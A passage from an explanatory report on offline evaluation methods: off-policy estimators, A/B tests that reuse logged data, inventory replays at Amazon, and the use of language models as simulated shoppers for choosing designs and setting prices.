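| Doubly robust | around zero |
| Direct method | negative |

The model behind the direct method was about 80 per cent accurate, but its estimates tended to be higher where the live results were lower. Egg suspects that the model was badly specified and that it made the doubly robust estimator worse too. The effect on the doubly robust estimator is odd, since correct probabilities should keep its estimates right on average however poor the model is. A bad model can add noise, but Egg does not settle the cause. He had expected plain weighting to do worst, because the random traffic looks very different from the policies under test, and he attributes its success to the amount of data. The variance of the estimates mostly disappeared at around a million transactions, a thousand times as many records as the two-price shop has.

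A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in the live results unexplained. It also doesn't measure the size of the errors, since estimates that were always double the live result would correlate with it perfectly. Egg lists root mean square error, which would measure this, among his metrics but reports only the correlations. The headline benefit of 9 to 54 million extra approved transactions over six months is a projected gain from finding good variants sooner.

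Adyen uses the estimates to decide which variants to test live. Egg argues that underestimating a good variant is therefore worse than overestimating a poor one. The A/B test will catch an overestimate, but if a low estimate rules out a good variant, nobody will test it.

The Korean internet company NAVER filters its advertising models in the same way, and one candidate with a low score never reached a live test. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that NAVER's estimates matched the direction of a two-week A/B test's results 92.9 per cent of the time, consistent with 13 of the 14 days. A simpler method predicted the direction much less well. Its average error was slightly smaller, but not significantly.

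Adyen's four estimators disagree so much that a team without a year of A/B tests would struggle to choose one. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan say that theory gives practitioners only limited guidance on this choice. They propose cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the log to check estimates made from the rest.

### Choosing the next experiment

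Old A/B tests can also help a firm decide what kind of test to run next. An adaptive experiment shifts customers towards the options that seem to suit them as results come in, which is worth the trouble only if different customers respond differently. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), Alves, Laurentino and colleagues at a research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú use doubly robust estimates from a finished A/B test to predict whether an adaptive experiment will be worth running.

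Alves and colleagues first tested this on simulated customers. In one case, option A succeeded 60 per cent of the time and option B 55 per cent, for every customer. In another, one group of customers did far better with A, a second did far better with B, and a third did equally well with both. They trained four adaptive policies on 3,000 simulated A/B records, ranked them with the doubly robust estimator, then ran them on 500 new customers, repeating the run 100 times. When customers did not differ, always choosing A gave about 302 successes, and the adaptive policies gave 298 to 301. With three groups, the adaptive policies gave 346 to 352 successes, while either option on its own gave about 234.

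Results varied across public datasets. Adaptive policies had no clear advantage over the best fixed choice in an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, but they had a consistent advantage in 2.5 million advertising records from Criteo. A job-training dataset with 614 people was too small and unbalanced to show whether they did better.

The offline ranking got the broad contrast right on the invented customers, but the new customers followed exactly the same probabilities as the old ones. Alves and colleagues call this a best case that does not show what happens when customers change. An adaptive policy also keeps learning once it is live, whereas the offline estimate scores it as a fixed rule. They defend the doubly robust estimator partly because its confidence interval overlapped that of the highest estimate in all 38 comparisons. This shows that the estimators agreed, but not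 that they were accurate.

### When a live test picks the wrong winner

Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that an offline estimate can identify the better of two algorithms more reliably than a live A/B test. Their data recorded how much of each of 3,327 videos every one of 1,411 users of a Chinese video app had watched, so they knew which of two recommendation algorithms was better. In 10,000 simulated tests of two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the averages of two separate arms picked the worse algorithm 27.49 per cent of the time. Inverse propensity weighting, using only the records from one arm, did so 9.05 per cent of the time.

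The weighted estimate of each algorithm on its own was actually noisier. What helped was that both estimates came from the same records. For any two estimates *Â* and *B̂*,

Var(*Â* − *B̂*) = Var(*Â*) + Var(*B̂*) − 2 Cov(*Â*, *B̂*).

Two separate arms contain different users, so the covariance between their estimates is zero and the two variances add up. One arm may happen to get keen users while the other gets bored ones. With separate arms, 20.26 per cent of the simulated tests overestimated the worse algorithm, underestimated the better one and so picked the wrong winner. With shared records, 3.39 per cent did. A run of keen users in a shared log raises both estimates, and most of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference weights each record's outcome in proportion to (*A* − *B*) / *A*, where *A* and *B* are the two algorithms' probabilities of making the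 recorded choice. A choice that both were equally likely to make has zero weight, so chance variation in its outcome can't affect the comparison.

By the same formula, the advantage disappears when algorithm A rarely makes a choice that B makes often, because the term *A* is then small and a few records get very large weights. The table shows both cases for the two-price shop. It gives the chance of picking the worse policy when each arm of an A/B test has 1,000 customers and the shared log contains only arm A, calculated from the variance formulas of Konishi and colleagues.

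| Policy A | Policy B | True gain from B | Separate arms | Shared log | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 for half of customers, £8 for the rest | £10 for 60 per cent, £8 for the rest | £0.02 | 46% | 32% | 25% |
| £10 for a tenth, £8 for the rest | £10 for everyone | £0.18 | 19% | 39% | 18% |

In the first row, where the policies are nearly the same, the shared log does better than the A/B test even though it uses half as many customers, but in the second, where the policies are very different, the A/B test is much better. Konishi and colleagues found the same pattern, with weighting failing as the algorithms became less alike.

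The last column shows their own method, which applies the weighting idea inside an A/B test. It defines a middle policy that resembles both A and B, then compares A with it on arm A's records and B with it on arm B's. With the best choice of middle policy, each record's weight simplifies to (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*), which lies between −1 and 1, so no single record can dominate the estimate. In their simulations, this method made fewer wrong choices than either alternative at every level of similarity. With moderately different algorithms, it needed 100 to 200 records to reduce wrong choices to 5 per cent, compared with 350 to 400 for separate arms. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) also uses the overlap between policies to reduce noise in live tests.

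These results depend on conditions that shops often fail to meet. Both policies must choose partly at random with known probabilities, and a shared log can be used to score B only if A had some chance of making every choice that B makes. Otherwise the estimate from the shared log is wrong, and more records will not correct it. The log in the simulations was one arm of the A/B test, so it was as recent as the test, but a firm's old records may describe customers who have since changed. If policy A always charges £8 and policy B always charges £14, they have no choices in common. The combined method then gives a weight of 1 to every customer in arm A and −1 to every customer in arm B, which is the ordinary A/B comparison.

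## Replays of recorded demand that the decision does not change

Off-policy evaluation can score a new policy only on records where the old one might have made the same choice. A shop deciding how much stock to order avoids this limit if demand is exogenous, meaning that its orders do not affect demand. Researchers can then apply any ordering policy to the recorded demand and need to simulate only the stock, which they can calculate for each week with simple arithmetic. Simulators of organ allocation that reuse records of past donors and patients rely on a similar assumption.

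### A week-by-week replay

Let *Iₜ₋₁* be the stock left over from last week, *Jₜ* this week's deliveries and *Dₜ* this week's demand. Then

stock on sale: *Sₜ* = *Iₜ₋₁* + *Jₜ*

sales = min(*Dₜ*, *Sₜ*)

stock left over: *Iₜ* = max(*Sₜ* − *Dₜ*, 0).

The deliveries *Jₜ* are the past orders whose lead time, the delay between ordering and delivery, ends in week *t*. In the equations, a sale is lost when a customer finds an empty shelf. This is roughly realistic, since surveys suggest that only 15 to 23 per cent of shoppers will wait for an out-of-stock item.

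Suppose a shop buys kettles for £12 and sells them for £20. It starts with 10 and pays for each order when it arrives a week later. Policy A orders 10 kettles every week. Policy B orders enough each week to bring the stock on sale plus the new order to 22.

| Week | Demand | A: stock on sale | A: sales | A: left over | B: stock on sale | B: sales | B: left over | B: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
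| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

Policy A takes £760 and pays £360 for deliveries, which leaves £400. Policy B sells two more kettles but finishes with £392 because it has bought more stock. If the leftover kettles are valued at cost, B finishes ahead, with £440 to A's £424. The policies tie if each leftover kettle is valued at £4. The researcher has to choose a value for the stock left when the replay ends, and in a short replay that choice can decide which policy wins.

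Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, prove that one set of records can score many policies at once. Suppose a replay covers *N* products for *T* weeks, and a product's weekly reward always lies within a range of width *R*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error in the average total reward per product is at most

*T* × *R* × √(log(2*M*/*δ*) / 2*N*)

for every one of *M* candidate policies. With 80,000 products, 1,000 policies and a 95 per cent guarantee, the limit is 0.8 per cent of *T* × *R*. With a million policies it is still only about 1 per cent. Estimating from matching decisions would need far more data. If the old policy had tossed a coin each week between two order sizes, only one product in 524,288 would have followed a given 19-week plan.

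The proof assumes that the products' histories are independent, but a cold winter changes the demand for thousands of products at once. Retail demand is also very uneven, and a few best-sellers can make *R* so large that 0.8 per cent of the range is a big share of the average product's reward.

### Amazon's ordering system

Madeka and colleagues built a replay at Amazon from weekly records of 80,000 products. They trained ordering policies on 104 weeks, starting in April 2017, and tested them on the last 19 weeks of the data. The reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the stock ordered. Their main method, DirectBackprop, uses the equations that track stock to calculate how a small change in each parameter of a neural network would have changed the total reward, then adjusts the parameters to increase it.

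The standard baseline, newsvendor, orders up to a target that balances the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock. The oracle policy had access to all future demand, prices, costs and lead times, and its reward is set to 100 in each column.

| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting with the actual stock | Starting with newsvendor's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | 29.3 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
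| Newsvendor adjusted for lead times | 47.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Augmented Random Search, another learned policy | 55.9 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| DirectBackprop | 58.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Madeka and colleagues put DirectBackprop's gain over newsvendor at 23 per cent, although the last column of their table gives 21 per cent. The gain over the adjusted newsvendor is only 7 per cent. DirectBackprop earned twice as much as newsvendor when starting with no stock, but Augmented Random Search came first when starting from the actual stock.

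Amazon then ran a 26-week live trial on 10,000 products, randomly assigning the ordering of each to DirectBackprop or the existing newsvendor system. Stock of the products assigned to DirectBackprop was about 12 per cent lower, give or take 6 points, with no significant difference in revenue. This is consistent with the replay, where DirectBackprop ordered less than the other policies and still earned more. But Amazon reported stock and revenue for the trial instead of the reward used in the replay, so the trial cannot confirm the 21 per cent.

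The replay also left out some features of real ordering. It assumed that suppliers always delivered the full order, placed no limits on order sizes, and drew lead times from a forecast instead of using actual ones. Madeka and colleagues warn that such omissions can change which policy is better. For example, when suppliers deliver less than the shop ordered, a policy that always overbuys has a useful reserve.

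### Demand that a stockout hid

The kettle replay used demand, but a shop's log records only sales. Suppose the shop had followed policy A during those four weeks and sold out in week 2. Its log would show sales of 8, 12, 6 and 12. Replaying policy B on those figures gives 38 sales, the same as A, because the log omits the two extra customers. In such a replay, no policy can sell more in any week than the old policy did. The test therefore favours policies that order less, because it never counts the sales they would lose above the old stock level.

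An online shop can estimate the missing demand from visits to its product pages. Madeka and colleagues multiply the number of views while a product was out of stock by the usual share of views that lead to a sale. If 5 per cent of views normally lead to a sale and the page had 400 views after the product ran out, the correction adds 20 to that week's demand. This assumes that those views would have led to sales at the usual rate. The version of the guarantee that allows for missing data includes a term for the average error in the estimated demand, which doesn't shrink as the number of products grows.

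Some datasets lack page views or even stock levels. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write ordering rules, tests them on retail data without reliable daily stock figures. It has to infer when products probably ran out and add an estimate of the missing sales, so part of the "recorded" demand in such a benchmark comes from a model.

A more general correction borrows from survival analysis, which estimates how long patients live even when a study loses touch with some of them before they die. Suppose a shop sold out after selling 12 kettles. The shop looks at other days when it had much more stock and demand reached at least 12. If demand averaged 15 on those days, it records 15 for the day it sold out. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* uses this kind of method. The method requires demand to be independent of the stock level after accounting for price, order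 size and recorded conditions, which is reasonable if shoppers don't know how much stock there is.

Filling in unrecorded demand with a single average creates its own error. If the true demand was equally likely to be 12 or 18, a policy that stocks 15 would sell 15 in the replay, but with real customers it would sell 12 or 15, an average of 13.5. The problem gets harder when strong demand this week predicts strong demand next week, because uncertainty about one week's demand then carries into the next. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* deals with this by basing each decision on everything recorded since the last week without a stockout. Even then, if the best policy would sometimes sell out for more weeks in a row than the old one ever did, the records are not enough to estimate its full value.

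The assumption that demand is independent of stock also fails if managers order more when they expect a busy week and don't record why. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) describes a product that at most one customer wants in each period. In 20 per cent of periods the shop had one unit in stock and nobody came, in another 20 per cent it sold one unit, and in the other 60 per cent it had none in stock. An order costs 0.30, an unsold unit 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80.

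If the periods without stock resembled the others, a customer would come half the time, and ordering and not ordering would both cost 0.40 on average. But Chen and colleagues allow the odds of a customer coming to be up to 11 times higher or lower in the periods without stock, so the chance that nobody comes could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. At 25 per cent, ordering costs 0.35 and not ordering 0.60, but at 75 per cent, ordering costs 0.45 and not ordering 0.20. Either decision could therefore be the better one given the same log, and the wrong one could cost an extra 0.25. More records of the same kind would not help, because the shop never sees demand when it has no stock.

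Past stock levels determine how much a replay can test. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) makes this point for single-period decisions, and *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) notes that a learner using old records cannot add to them. A shop that always stocked 12 kettles can use its sales records to score a policy that stocks 8, but it needs a model of demand to score one that stocks 20.

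### Many products in one warehouse

Products also compete for warehouse space. A replay of 80,000 products has 80,000 demand histories but only one history of Amazon's capacity limits, so a policy that worked under those limits might fail under others.

Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, therefore replayed real demand against 100 invented histories of storage limits, with sudden rises and falls like those when a warehouse opens or closes. In their system, a neural network sets an internal charge for storage space. When space is short, the charge rises and the ordering policy buys less. They compared this system with an existing policy that orders up to a target and uses charges from a conventional planning method. The test covered 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023.

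| Measure, starting from existing stock and orders | Learned policy and learned charges | Order-up-to policy and conventional charges |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the storage limit | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Weeks more than 10% over the limit | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Reward (100 = order-up-to policy without limits) | 100.7 | 99.1 |

Without storage limits, the learned policy earned 2.1 per cent more than the order-up-to policy in this test, compared with a 21 per cent gain in the 2022 study. The two tests used different periods, products and starting stocks, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to treat either figure as a forecast of the gain elsewhere. Eisenach and colleagues don't report a live test. They note that many of their invented limits were much tighter than real ones, and they leave a test against Amazon's actual capacity history to future work.

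### Comparing the simulator with real deliveries

Amazon has since compared this kind of simulator with what happened after two deployments. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) wanted to forecast inbound stock, the total volume arriving at warehouses, under a new ordering policy. Warehouse managers need this forecast before the policy starts, when there are no records of the policy in use. One deployment was a year-long randomised trial on about 20,000 products. The other lasted three months, used a different policy and covered about 100,000 products.

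They first tested the simulator. Each week they started it from the real stock position, gave it the demand, prices and lead times that actually occurred, and let the new policy place orders. The simulated total for inbound stock was off by an average of 13.2 per cent in the year-long trial and 11.8 per cent in the shorter deployment. Because the simulator used actual demand, these errors come from its model of ordering and delivery, not from poor demand forecasts.

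For individual products in the year-long trial, Wang and colleagues estimated how much the real value rose for each one-unit increase in the simulated value. This slope is 1 if the simulated values have the right scale. *R*² measures how closely the individual values agree and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Quantity | Slope | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Inbound stock | 0.67 | 0.47 |
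| Stock held | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When the simulator ordered 100 units, the real system tended to order about 70. Wang and colleagues suggest that limits in the production system changed the orders, but they didn't confirm this. The high agreement for sales is less impressive because the simulator used the real demand and restarted from the real stock each week. Without the weekly restarts, sales still matched well, with an *R*² of 0.87, but the *R*² for inbound stock fell from 0.47 to 0.12.

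The main errors came from the modelled orders and deliveries, not the stock equations. When Wang and colleagues put the real orders, deliveries and sales into those equations, the result closely matched the recorded stock.

Random assignment also made it possible to check whether demand was exogenous. If it was, demand should have been about the same for products under the new and old policies. Demand and lead times showed small but statistically significant differences between the groups, while prices and costs did not. Imperfect correction for stockouts in the demand figures might explain part of the difference in demand, as might customers responding to better availability.

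They then trained one forecasting model on simulated deliveries under the new policy and another of the same type on real deliveries under older policies. The table gives each model's average error in forecasting the real inbound stock.

| Deployment | Training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 products, one year | Simulated | 13.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
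| 20,000 products, one year | Older real data | 15.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 products, three months | Simulated | 12.7% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| 100,000 products, three months | Older real data | 25.6% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 25.2% |

The model trained on simulated data did better in every column. Its advantage in the year-long trial was small, and the confidence intervals overlap, but in the other deployment it reduced the error by about half or more. Simulating the relevant policy, even imperfectly, was more useful than having accurate records of a different one. Correcting the forecasts with the first few weeks of real deliveries reduced some errors further, in the best case from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent.

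These results concern forecasts of inbound stock, not the profit gained from a policy. The simulated gain would be right only if the simulator's errors were about the same for the old and new policies. Wang and colleagues found that the simulator's accuracy depended on the policy, although part of that difference was expected because they compared some simulated results with those of products that had followed the old policy. Researchers could use the year-long trial to test the simulated gain directly, by simulating both policies and comparing the difference in profit with the difference between the two randomly chosen groups.

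### When the records depend on the old decision

A replay can count the same demand twice when customers switch products. If the kettle shop runs out of kettles and one customer buys a teapot instead, the log shows an extra teapot sale. A replay that corrects for the stockout adds back the lost kettle sale but keeps the teapot sale, so a policy that never runs out of kettles gets credit for both. The guarantees for the Amazon replays assume independent products, which excludes this kind of switching.

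Suppliers can also react to the decision. Madeka and colleagues note that the unit cost may depend on the size of the order, and that the log contains no lead time for a week without an order. If a policy doubles an order, the supplier might offer a discount or take longer to deliver, but the replay would use the old cost and an estimated lead time.

Price is an even bigger problem, because demand recorded at one price does not show what demand would have been at another. Amazon's replay avoids this by treating prices as outside the company's control, on the grounds that Amazon matches competitors' prices. Replay cannot evaluate a system that chooses its own prices unless a demand model predicts how demand would respond to them.

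Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they test network software on recorded traffic, which they call a trace. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "exogenous trace" for the assumption that a new algorithm would not have changed the recording. Its main example is video streaming, where a video is split into short chunks and an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each one. The player keeps a stock of downloaded video, which, like the stock of kettles, grows as chunks arrive and shrinks as the viewer watches. When the stock runs out, the video stalls.

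An ordinary replay assumes that the download speed in the log would have been the same with any algorithm. But connections take time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small, low-quality video chunks tends to get lower speeds. The logged speeds therefore depend partly on the old algorithm's choices, just as sales records depend partly on a manager's pricing habits.

Alomar and colleagues correct for this with data from a randomised trial. Suppose the download speed equals the quality of the network multiplied by a factor for the chunk size. One algorithm always requests small chunks and averages 2 megabits per second, while another always requests large ones and averages 3. Random assignment gives both algorithms the same average network quality, so the factor for large chunks must be 1.5 times the factor for small ones. A recorded speed of 4 megabits per second with small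 chunks then becomes an estimated 6 with large ones. The full method replaces this multiplication with neural networks, which estimate the hidden network conditions so that the algorithm that produced a record can't be identified from the estimates.

The CausalSim paper used about ten months of data from Puffer, a public streaming experiment that assigned five algorithms at random to more than 230,000 streams. For each of three algorithms, it removed that algorithm's records and predicted the share of time its streams would spend stalled. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2 to 28 per cent, and those of an ordinary replay from 49 to 68 per cent.

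Alomar and colleagues also used the simulators to choose new settings for an algorithm called BOLA1, which had stalled much more than another algorithm, BBA. The ordinary replay predicted that the retuned version would stall 34 per cent more than BBA. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58 per cent more than the retuned version. When they ran the retuned version on Puffer, BBA stalled 43 per cent more, so the ordinary replay had ranked the two algorithms wrongly even though its stock equation was correct.

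CausalSim needs records from a randomized trial of several sufficiently different algorithms. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the hidden conditions, so it would fail, for instance, for a change that sends the video along another network route. A shop's decisions can affect its hidden demand too, if customers who keep finding empty shelves start shopping elsewhere.

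## Language models as simulated customers

A replay works only where customers would have behaved the same way under the new decision. To test a change that customers react to, researchers can use a language model to simulate the customer. The model will produce a response even for a product that has never been sold, at a price that appears in no log. A seller may want to know which of two options will do better, how much better, or what price to charge, and the evidence for these three uses is quite different.

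### Building a simulated shopper

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Shopify, which hosts online shops, builds simulated shoppers from each shop's records. The system sorts past visits into five groups by features such as length, products viewed and money spent. A language model lists the kinds of product each group viewed, and each simulated shopper gets a goal, such as finding running shoes. If 10 per cent of a group's visitors put something in their carts, 10 per cent of its simulated shoppers are ready to buy and the rest are only looking.

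Each shopper also gets a profile that covers price sensitivity, depth of browsing, and interest in luxury, performance and ethics. A customer who looks at £100 shoes and buys a £40 pair counts as a budget shopper, because the pair they bought was less than half the price of the pair they viewed. This trait describes purchases at existing prices, not how the customer would respond to a price change.

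The model receives the goal, the profile, a simplified version of the current web page and a log of its earlier steps, then chooses the next action. Castelo and colleagues send 600 simulated shoppers to each shop and compare how many add something to the cart under the old and new designs.

Many studies don't simulate browsing. They describe a shopper, a product and a price, ask the model whether the shopper would buy, and repeat the question to get a purchase rate. Reading off the probability that the model gives to each answer is more efficient. In a test with two brands of nappies, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that these probabilities varied about 24 times less between runs than single choices did. This makes the model's demand curve easier to estimate, but no closer to that of real customers. The last step is to weight the simulated shoppers to match the customer base,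 as Huang and Wang did with their 50 personas.

### Choosing the better option

Castelo and colleagues checked their simulated shoppers against 20 real shops that had changed their theme (the site's design and layout). The merchants had chosen when to make these changes, so the researchers compared the share of visitors who added items to their carts before and after. They excluded shops where a promotion, a price change or the season might explain the difference. The table shows how well the simulation matched the real changes, with and without some of its parts.

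| Simulated shoppers | Shops where the change had the right direction | Correlation with the size of the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69% | 0.64 |
| Profiles from similar shops instead of the shop itself | 62% | 0.27 |
| Goals but no profiles | 52% | 0.27 |
| No log of earlier steps | 55% | 0.29 |

The full system got the direction of the change right for about 14 of the 20 shops, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. Some of the errors may come from noise in the simulation, since two identical runs, each with 700 shoppers, agreed on the direction for only about 73 per cent of shops. The researchers also chose shops where the real change was large enough to measure, so their test does not show how often the system would report a difference between two designs that perform equally well. This situation is common, since more than half of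 Adyen's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive.

In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) asked language models which of two slates (ordered lists of songs or news stories) a given user would prefer. Models tend to favour a list because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked six times and swapped the two slates in half of the prompts. They used the answers to rank six recommendation systems, then compared the ranking with scores calculated from users' logged choices.

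The rank correlation was between 0 and 0.40, depending on how much the scores rewarded accuracy or variety. A correlation of 0 means that half of the pairs of systems are in the right order, and 0.40 means about 70 per cent are. With only six systems, none of these values was statistically significant. Off-policy estimates did much better when the score rewarded accuracy (0.80 and 1.00) but had negative correlations when it rewarded variety. Bonin and colleagues stress that the models' ranking was more stable, but its correlation was consistently low. They did not run a live test, and they recommend the method only for choosing which systems to test live.

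The strongest result for choosing between options comes from a survey in which Japanese respondents ranked ten kinds of sushi. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rank the sushi as people of various ages and regions would, then used its rankings to choose two kinds to offer. That choice gave 96 per cent of the best possible satisfaction among 600 real respondents. Choosing from random rankings gave 71 per cent, from the rankings of five real people 91 per cent, and from those of 15 real people 98 per cent. However, GPT-4o's ranking for a given person was about as far from that person's own ranking as from a stranger's.

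This evidence supports using simulated shoppers the way Adyen uses its off-policy estimates, to draw up a generous shortlist for live tests.

### Estimating the size of the difference

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated effects with a real A/B test of two product-ranking policies on one of Asia's largest e-commerce platforms. The researchers ran the same policies on 10,000 simulated users, 5,000 for each, and measured the difference in clicks per product shown. The table divides each simulated difference by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

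| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| OPTD, the researchers' own method | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol, a large general-purpose model | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna, a large general-purpose model | 2.154 |

The right policy did better in all eight simulators, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.4 per cent of the real one, which is barely a difference, to more than double it. AlignUSER, Shop-R1, Customer-R1, STA and OPTD are all versions of the small Qwen model further trained to imitate shoppers, so such training does not guarantee a realistic response.

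A simulator can match ordinary behaviour well and still misestimate a policy's effect, which is the same difficulty as with held-out error. In single shopping sessions, Customer-R1's overall click rate was within 2.3 percentage points of the real one, while STA's was off by 10.8 points, but STA reproduced more of the policy's effect. OPTD matched ordinary behaviour best and also came closest on the effect, but still underestimated it by 29 per cent. In a separate check, people correctly picked out OPTD's simulated sessions from real ones only 38.7 per cent of the time, and in many other cases said they were unsure.

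Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these ratios. If the real policy raised the click rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent and each simulated group saw 50,000 products, even a perfect simulator's ratio would have a standard error of about 0.28, as large as OPTD's distance from 1.

If OPTD always returned 71 per cent of the real effect, the platform could divide its estimates by 0.71, but one pair of policies cannot show whether the ratio is constant. A firm would have to simulate many of its past A/B tests and check whether the same correction worked for all of them. Until then, it has little reason to put a simulated lift into a budget. Gui and Toubia, whose work on prices follows, cite a larger comparison that also found errors in the size of simulated effects. Across 70 American survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically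 too large.

These checks with real shoppers cover clicks, carts and page designs. Castelo and colleagues left out shops that had changed their prices. Among the simulated shoppers who acted differently under the two themes, fewer than one in a hundred rejected a product because of its price.

### Why changing the price in a prompt changes other things

In a good price experiment, only the price varies. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that this is hard to achieve with a language model. They described 40 common grocery and household products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that the prompt left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

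Suppose a shopper buys a carton of juice only if it costs at most 10 per cent more than the rival brand, which sells for £2. At £3, the shopper doesn't buy it. But if the model infers from the £3 price that the shop is expensive and assumes the rival costs £2.80, the simulated shopper does. The model's training text mostly reflects a world where expensive products are sold alongside other expensive products, so the simulated data are confounded much like the busy-day shop's records.

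Gui and Toubia then asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the same products at randomly chosen prices. The share who said yes fell steadily as the price rose. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's purchases rose with the price at first and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero.

A better model would not remove the problem, because the question is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks how many items the busy-day shop sells at £14. The answer is 42 if the manager chose that price in the usual way, since those days are busy, and 30 if somebody set the price regardless of how busy the shop was. A prompt that mentions only the price doesn't distinguish the two cases, so even a perfect model would get one of them wrong.

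Adding missing details such as shoppers' ages and incomes to the prompt improved the simulated demand curve. But when Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers often ignore the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. In another test, the researchers increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30, and the error fell at first and then rose.

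Gui and Toubia got better results when they revised the prompt to tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. The revision reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1 and just over 60 per cent. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the test with GPT-4o. Without an explanation of the experiment, the demand curve again rose and then fell, partly because the model's written reasoning treated a price of zero as a likely mistake. With the explanation, purchases fell steadily from nearly 100 per cent at the lowest prices to about 40 per cent at the highest.

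### How strongly models react to price

A demand curve that slopes downwards can still lead to the wrong price. In the busy-day shop, the recorded and true lines both slope downwards, but one leads the shop to charge £14 and the other £10. The slope also varies widely between language models. *PriceBench* (2026) measured it in models that make bookings on a user's behalf and found a coefficient on the logarithm of the price of −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B. In a standard choice model, a 10 per cent price rise would therefore roughly halve the odds of a booking with GPT-5.4 and cut them by about 4 per cent with Qwen3 30B.

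The models also differ in the shape of their response to price. Of the 21 that reacted to price in the expected way, ten fitted a form in which a $50 discount has the same effect on a $100 booking as on an $800 one. Another ten fitted a form in which only the percentage discount matters, and one fitted both equally well. These models were acting as booking agents, not imitating human shoppers, but the results show how much a simulated demand curve could depend on which model a researcher uses.

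*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulated human shoppers and found an elasticity of 2.58 for those described as price-sensitive and 0.76 for those described as indifferent to price. Price-sensitive shoppers should have the higher elasticity, but a pricing system also needs accurate values. With an elasticity of 0.76, raising the price always increases revenue, so an optimiser would choose the highest price allowed. With an elasticity of 2.58 and a unit cost of £10, the most profitable price is £16.33. If the real elasticity were 1.5, the best price would be £30, and charging £16.33 would lose about a fifth of the possible profit. The study checks the simulated shoppers against general patterns in how people buy, which cannot show which elasticity a particular shop faces.

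### Setting a price

Baek and colleagues tested prices directly, using auctions in the Philippines in which people bid for six improved versions of a cocoa product. The rules made it best for people to bid what the product was worth to them, and each bid was the extra amount they would pay over the 44-peso ordinary version. The researchers had four language models simulate these bids in eight ways, found the most profitable price for the simulated bids, and calculated the profit at that price from 100 real bidders.

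The table gives that profit as a percentage of the best possible. Each column averages over a range of unit costs.

| Bids used to choose the price | Cost 0–32 pesos | Cost 0–66 pesos | Cost 0–100 pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 72% | 68% | 67% |
| Language models, range over 32 set-ups | 87–96% | 68–85% | 46–79% |
| 5 real bids | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 real bids | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| 20 real bids | 94% | 91% | 86% |

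At low costs, every set-up beat random numbers, and most did at least as well as five real bids. At high costs, only a few bidders will pay enough to leave a profit, so the price has to be almost exactly right. Many set-ups did worse than random numbers there. Twenty real bids beat all 32 set-ups in the two wider cost ranges, so a seller who can collect bids from 20 people under similar conditions has little need for the simulation, except perhaps for a product with a wide margin.

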